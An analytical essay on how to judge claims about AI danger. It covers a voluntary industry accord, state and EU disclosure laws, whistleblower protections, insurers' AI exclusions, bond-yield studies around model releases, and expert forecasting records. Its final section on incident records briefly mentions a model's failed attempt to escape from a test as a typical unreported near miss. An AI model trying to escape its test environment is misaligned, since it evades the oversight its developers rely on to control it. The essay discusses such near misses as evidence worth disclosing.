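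Meanwhile, on 29 September, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint promise to the government. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that its internal controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

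Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audit results. It also does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan, an economist, explored how the lack of a speed limit might affect risk in a model of three competing companies, assuming a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. If audits pushed every company to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only to about 54 percent, because companies would respond to the lower danger by racing faster. A much lower starting figure would shrink all the results, but the mechanism does not depend on it.

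For now, the main penalty for breaking such a promise is bad publicity, which has already been tested. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo without a definite conclusion. The public learned of this less than three weeks after the project was announced because Apollo had kept the right to describe its own limits. It is unclear whether OpenAI will restore the access, and nobody can compel it to.

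### Laws on what companies say about risk

Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. Until they do, the law mainly regulates what companies say and publish. Few of the rules mention exaggeration, and most would be easier to use against a company that hid a danger than against one that overstated it.

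| Law | Position in December 2026 | Threat inflation | Threat deflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covered on paper | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Covered on paper | Covered |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Only in information given to regulators | Covered, mostly out of public view |
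| US securities law | In force | Covered if it misleads investors about what a product can do | Covered if it hides an important risk from investors |

SB 53 comes closest to a general rule against misleading the public about AI danger. It forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law exempts a statement made in good faith only if it was also reasonable under the circumstances.

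The wording covers false alarms as well as false reassurances. In practice, a company that exaggerates a risk is unlikely to be sued. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and one who sued a company for overstating a danger would look foolish if something then went wrong. Most alarming statements are also forecasts. A court could establish whether a company invented a test result, but not whether a 10 percent chance of extinction should have been 2 percent. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague claims, because precise ones are easier to prove false, even though they are more useful to the public.

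SB 53 does not cover exaggerated claims by anyone other than a developer. The trillion-dollar estimate of cybercrime came from a security vendor, and the claim about AI-driven ransomware came from a university and a software firm, so the law would not have covered either one even if it had concerned a catastrophe. Venture capitalists and chip makers can also call the danger imaginary without breaking SB 53, unless they train frontier models themselves.

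The law also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe, as far as possible, what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one. These requirements do little when nobody has run the relevant test.

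The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only large developers face it. Anthropic takes in that much roughly every eight minutes, based on its revenue for July to September 2026. A lawsuit would still hurt a company that advertises its honesty, and it would let the attorney general demand internal documents. No widely reported case has tested the clause, so it is unclear what courts would consider reasonable.

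New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The 72-hour deadline works against deflation because a company will have less time to decide how to present bad news. A company that invents good or bad news on its own initiative faces much the same risk as in California.

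The European Union relies more on reports to officials. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules or for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $16.8 billion every quarter, 3 percent would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

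Because the European rule covers incomplete information, it is more effective against selective disclosure than a ban on false statements. A company that gave the Commission only its reassuring test results could break the rule even if all of them were accurate. But the rule applies to what companies tell the Commission, so a boastful press release would not break it, and officials don't publish most of what they learn. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions.

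American securities law has produced the clearest cases against inflated claims about AI, though none of the best-known ones concerns danger. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025 federal authorities charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised over $42 million for software that he said completed purchases automatically, but prosecutors said human workers completed them.

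A danger claim could lead to a similar case if it was also a claim about what a model can do. If a company told investors that its model could break into any bank, and its own tests showed otherwise, people who bought shares because of that claim would have lost money on a false statement of fact. A prediction that future models may threaten humanity would carry much less legal risk for the company. Federal law protects public companies from many private suits over statements that they label as forecasts and accompany with suitable warnings, although this protection does not cover initial public offerings. Lawyers also have little reason to sue unless the share price falls, and an exaggerated account of a model's power might keep the price high for years.

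Congress may yet change all this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026 that is not law, has sections on transparency, audits by independent organisations and protection for whistleblowers.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal information that a company never showed its auditors. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. It also prohibits contracts that prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about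 their report.

This part of SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem while working on something else may have to rely on weaker general laws. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. Yet much of what the public knows from insiders came through the press. Daniel Kokotajlo revealed OpenAI's exit agreements by talking to a reporter, and the staff who doubted that new models were safe to release also talked to reporters.

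Even modest whistleblower protection can make silence more informative when several people would know about a danger. Suppose ten employees would know, and each would report the danger with probability 0.1. All ten would stay silent 35 percent of the time, so silence would be about 3 times as likely without a danger as with one. If protection raised each person's probability to 0.3, all ten would stay silent only 3 percent of the time, and silence would be about 35 times as likely without a danger as with one. The real gain would be smaller because colleagues influence each other. The public would also need to hear about the reports, since a report that goes only to a regulator leaves outsiders no better informed.

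SB 53 gives less protection to an employee who thinks the company is exaggerating a danger. With no danger to report, the employee is protected only for reporting that the company broke the law, for instance by making a materially misleading statement. The employee also risks more among colleagues, because saying that a model is less dangerous than advertised can look both disloyal and careless.

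Securities law is more even-handed. It protects employees of public companies who report that their company is deceiving shareholders, whether by overstatement or understatement. Anthropic's employees have been in this group since November 2026. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to keep staff from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements did this. In cases with penalties over $1 million, the commission pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects. The reward gives informants a financial interest too, but they receive nothing unless their claim leads to a successful case.

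Since August 2026, the EU's general law on whistleblowers has covered violations of the AI Act. It protects employees who go public if they have reported a problem to the authorities and seen no proper action, or if they have good reason to believe there is an imminent danger to the public. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports. These protections concern breaches of the act, so they cover an employee who reveals a hidden test result more clearly than one who says the company's warnings are hype.

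## What insurers, markets and independent forecasters add

Insurers, bond investors and independent forecasters can assess an AI company's risks without working there, as whistleblowers must, or getting permission to see its models, as auditors must. Insurers and investors also lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to judge it carefully, though not to publish their conclusions.

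### Premiums, capacity and exclusions

An insurance premium has to cover the average claim, the insurer's costs and some reward for taking on the risk of a very bad year. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim each year. Claims will average $10 million a year, or $10,000 per business. If the claims are independent, the total will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so an insurer can charge a little over $10,000 and keep a modest reserve.

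Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a fault that harms them all. The insurer's average payout is still $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. An insurer with $200 million cannot promise to pay that, whatever premium it charges.

Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, says in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that the insurance industry cannot yet offer enough cover to companies that provide AI models. He says insurers cannot afford a mistake by one provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". People familiar with one AI company's policy disagreed about its size, but all said it fell far short of the cost of several multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

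An insurer can also exclude a risk by stating in the policy that it will not pay for losses of that kind. Verisk, whose policy templates many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

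The insurer WR Berkley went further. Its exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals rules out any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity have also filed exclusions with state regulators. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report from April that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests.

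An insurer can use an approved exclusion but does not have to. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects customers' bargaining at policy renewal to influence how widely insurers adopt exclusions, and suggests that some insurers may instead cover AI for an extra premium.

### What an exclusion reveals

Insurers exclude both risks they think are large and risks they cannot measure. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 million claim and the other half have a 5 percent chance. Expected claims average $25,500 per customer. If customers know which group they belong to and the insurer does not, the safer ones will refuse to pay $25,500 to cover expected claims of $1,000. Bad cars drove out good ones in Akerlof's used-car market in the same way. Once the safer customers leave, the insurer needs $50,000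 from each of the rest. The insurer may stop offering cover altogether, although the average customer was a reasonable risk.

An insurance exclusion is weak evidence of high expected losses. If insurers would exclude a very dangerous new technology with probability 0.8 and a merely unfamiliar one with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3. An exclusion should then raise the estimated probability that the technology is very dangerous from 20 percent to only 25 percent.

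Insurers also seem to have been more concerned about ordinary lawsuits than catastrophes. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that they pointed to recent legal cases, and that AIG told Illinois regulators to expect more claims. An insurer asking for permission to exclude a risk has a reason to make it sound large.

According to the law firm Fenwick, many policies used to provide "silent AI" cover, paying for AI losses under general wording that never mentioned AI. Insurers had not priced the risk separately, so their premiums contained little information about it, and the earlier lack of exclusions did not mean that they thought AI was safe.

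A price from an insurer that does cover AI would be more informative. If a company sells $1 million of cover for $20,000, it presumably thinks the chance of a full claim is below 2 percent. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, lists it, Armilla AI and Testudo among the start-ups that now offer such cover. These start-ups gain if businesses fear AI enough to buy insurance but not so much that they avoid using it. A start-up may also underprice its cover to win customers.

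*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could make frontier AI safer. Insurers can audit their customers, pay for safety research and refuse to cover careless companies. But they have underpriced risks to gain market share, and have sometimes encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information. Trout recommends a legal requirement that would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), to cover a few major developers against catastrophes. If OpenAI had to help pay for a disaster at Anthropic, it would have a strong reason to inspect Anthropic's safeguards, and the premium would reflect what it found. The requirement would exclude insurers owned by a single customer, since a company that insures itself can choose its own price. Trout does not expect the market to produce this arrangement on its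 own.

CSIS warns that many businesses are effectively prohibited from any activity they cannot insure. So far there is little sign of this in AI companies' sales. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the quarter that began about ten weeks after the April report on exclusions.

### Why AI should affect interest rates

Bond markets reflect the views of investors with a great deal of money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors' expectations about AI should affect long-term real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or to be dead by then. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

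A standard formula in economics, extended to include extinction, makes the argument more precise:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × expected growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and economists often set it at about 2. If impatience is 1 percent, expected growth is 1 percent and nobody expects extinction, the rate is 3 percent. If expected growth rises to 5 percent a year, the rate rises to 11 percent. If growth stays at 1 percent but investors see a 5 percent chance of extinction each year, the rate is 8 percent.

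In an earlier blog post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. In a later paper, they found that higher real rates had tended to precede faster growth in four countries, including the United States and Britain, though they acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

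Even if the theory is right, a high interest rate would not show that investors think AI is dangerous, because they might instead expect AI to make everyone rich.

### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tracks US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the releases made investors expect either explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

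Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with randomly chosen dates and with dates of other economic news. They also repeated the analysis without one, two or three of the releases. The falls in yields remained, and most of the effect came from releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their expected date for general AI.

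By the formula above, the average fall in yields of 0.098 percentage points could mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points, since γ is 2. It could also mean that they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by 0.098 points. Both readings are odd, because yields fell most when AI seemed to be advancing faster.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron suggest that the fall in yields could reflect good news. If productivity grows faster, the US government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully took it into account. A rise of about 0.013 points in expected growth would then explain the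 fall of 0.09 points that they report around 17 releases. The same fall in yields therefore implies slightly slower or slightly faster growth, depending on the model.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, makes both explanations harder to accept. He added open models, whose weights anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release, rose by about as much around the median open release, and barely changed overall. If AI makes government debt safer by raising tax revenue, open models should do so too. Corporate bond yields followed a similar pattern, even though tax revenue does not make a company's debt safer. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back.

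He also added up the effects reported in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, from July 2025. If changing beliefs about extreme outcomes explained those effects, releases in 2023 and 2024 would have cut the yearly chance investors assigned to such an outcome by 3 percentage points. Unless that chance had been rising between releases, investors must have started with at least 3 percent a year, or 46 percent over 20 years. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought the risk was this high in 2022.

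Several other mechanisms would push yields in different directions:

| What investors come to expect from AI | Effect on long-term yields |
|---|---|
| Much faster growth for most people | Up |
| Human extinction | Up |
| A disaster that people survive | Down, because safe savings become more valuable |
| A more uncertain future | Down, because people save more as a precaution |
| Gains that go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot | Down |
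| Higher tax revenue | Down, for government bonds |

The studies are decent evidence that investors take AI seriously, but they provide almost no evidence about how dangerous investors think it is. More releases may not settle that question, because both studies cover several weeks around each release, and it is becoming harder to separate one model's effect from the next's. Google alone released four models in seven weeks in late 2026.

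### Bets that nobody could collect

Markets are particularly bad at pricing extinction. A contract that pays $100 if AI kills everyone is worthless, however likely extinction is, because the buyer would not be alive to collect. So a price near zero would not show that traders consider extinction unlikely.

The price of a bet on human survival does not reveal the chance of extinction. Suppose a government bond that pays $100 in 2050 costs $40 today. A contract that pays $100 in 2050 only if humanity survives should also cost $40, because the bond's payout would be worthless too if everyone were dead. The two prices would be equal whether the chance of extinction was 1 percent or 50 percent. Andrews and Farboodi prove more generally that if two assets pay out at the same time, the ratio of their prices depends only on futures in which money still has value.

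Interest rates can in principle reflect the chance of extinction, but only in combination with everything else in the table. An investor who thinks the market has underestimated that chance can bet on rates rising, but benefits only if other investors come to agree early enough for the investor to spend the gains.

Share prices miss much of the harm from smaller disasters too. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $1 trillion. The share price therefore reflects no more than a tenth of the damage, even if investors estimate the danger perfectly.

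### Independent forecasters and company leaders

Forecasters can estimate the probability of an event that no insurer or investor could pay out on. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts "fall far short of the warnings from AI lab leaders" about imminent superintelligence.

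The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the median expert expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it arrived this century. Sam Altman has said that it will probably arrive during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Part of the gap may come from definitions. Altman did not commit himself to one as specific as the panel's, which requires a system to outperform top-10% professionals in every office occupation, cost no more than five times as much as human labour and convince most of the panel that it qualifies.

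The panel also expects less danger than some company insiders do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 1 percent if AI progress is slow, and 5 percent if AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent.

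Experts thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent, and the public said 35 percent. The superforecasters are a useful check on the experts because most of them do not depend on AI for a living.

Results from such panels depend heavily on the question. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and they gave 18 of those risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. However much the risks overlap, that implies at least a 10 percent chance of some catastrophe, far above the other panel's 1 percent by 2030 with rapid progress. The two groups probably had different kinds of catastrophe in mind.

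A forecast can also be reported as the answer to a question that the survey did not ask. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the Forecasting Research Institute's statement that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030. A respondent who was certain that progress would not be rapid, but that 23 percent of the panel would call it rapid anyway, would also have answered 23 percent.

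### Who has been right so far

In 2022 the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about a range of threats and technologies. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four tests of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

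Company leaders have tended to err in the other direction. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor (2025) judged most predictions about 2025 in an informal collection too optimistic about AI's abilities. Taylor acknowledges a selection effect, since people who expect little to happen rarely make memorable predictions.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Reached in July 2025 |
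| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Reached in July 2025 |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false, according to Taylor |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | False in the relevant sense, according to Taylor |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | By the end of 2026, AI completes software tasks that take people 3.4 hours, with 80% success | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

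Some of the leaders' wrong predictions now look less wrong. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, so Amodei seems to have been wrong mainly about the date. Many critics thought the scenario *AI 2027* was far too fast. Its follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. At 80 percent, something expected in two years takes two and a half.

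Sceptics have done worst at forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The most sceptical quarter put it at about 30 percent. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems.

These results count against the people who expected slow progress, but less than a simple tally suggests. On the four AI questions from 2022, the experts gave the actual outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

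The scores also measure how well forecasters predict what AI can do, and those who do this well may not be as good at predicting danger. Among the 2022 participants, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. But the panel's estimates of danger are about five times as high if progress is rapid, and its members have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. Someone who trusts the panel's reasoning about risk should therefore give its estimates for rapid progress more weight than the panel did.

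One survey came closer to testing forecasts of danger. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom expected human-level AI soon, predicted that year's AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, they were nearly right about several benchmarks, but they expected a best score of 62 percent on a test of hacking skills and the actual best was 82 percent. Some had thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny, but in this case the companies published them.

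The same forecasters gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, but the company did so. A forecast is not independent of a company if the company determines the outcome. OpenAI decides this rating itself, so the forecasters were predicting its judgement as well as the danger.

Forecasters have interests of their own. The forecasting firm Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of when AI would outperform superforecasters told "a very different story" from its full report. Good Judgment has reason to defend human forecasters, and the institute has reason to want striking findings. Readers can compare the summary with the full report.

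### Records of incidents

To score a forecast of harm, someone has to record the harm. Public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, so their totals depend on what journalists find interesting. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful incidents every year. If journalists report 5 percent of them one year and 10 percent the next, the catalogue's total doubles from 50 to 100 even though AI has not become more dangerous. A rising total can also hide an improvement. If incidents double while users triple, the risk to each user falls by a third.

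Official records depend on what victims choose to report. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. This total avoids the cybercrime surveys' problem of extrapolating from a few answers to a whole population, but it does not show how much of the loss involved AI. The institute's experts expected reported losses of $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Even an accurate count in 2031 would not show whether AI had caused the difference.

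Companies know most about incidents that harmed nobody, such as a model's failed attempt to escape from a test. These near misses are the most useful records for judging future danger, and the easiest to keep quiet about. A company that looks hard for near misses and reports every one will appear more dangerous than one that does not look.

Insurers could supply some of the missing information about AI losses, because a business that hides a loss from the public may still report it to its insurer to be paid. But when a policy excludes AI, the business has no reason to file a claim, and the insurer never learns of the loss. Insurers that exclude AI because they lack data therefore stop collecting the data they would need to price it. CSIS proposes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology keep a database of AI incidents, and that the federal government cover part of the largest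 losses so that insurers can afford to insure AI again.
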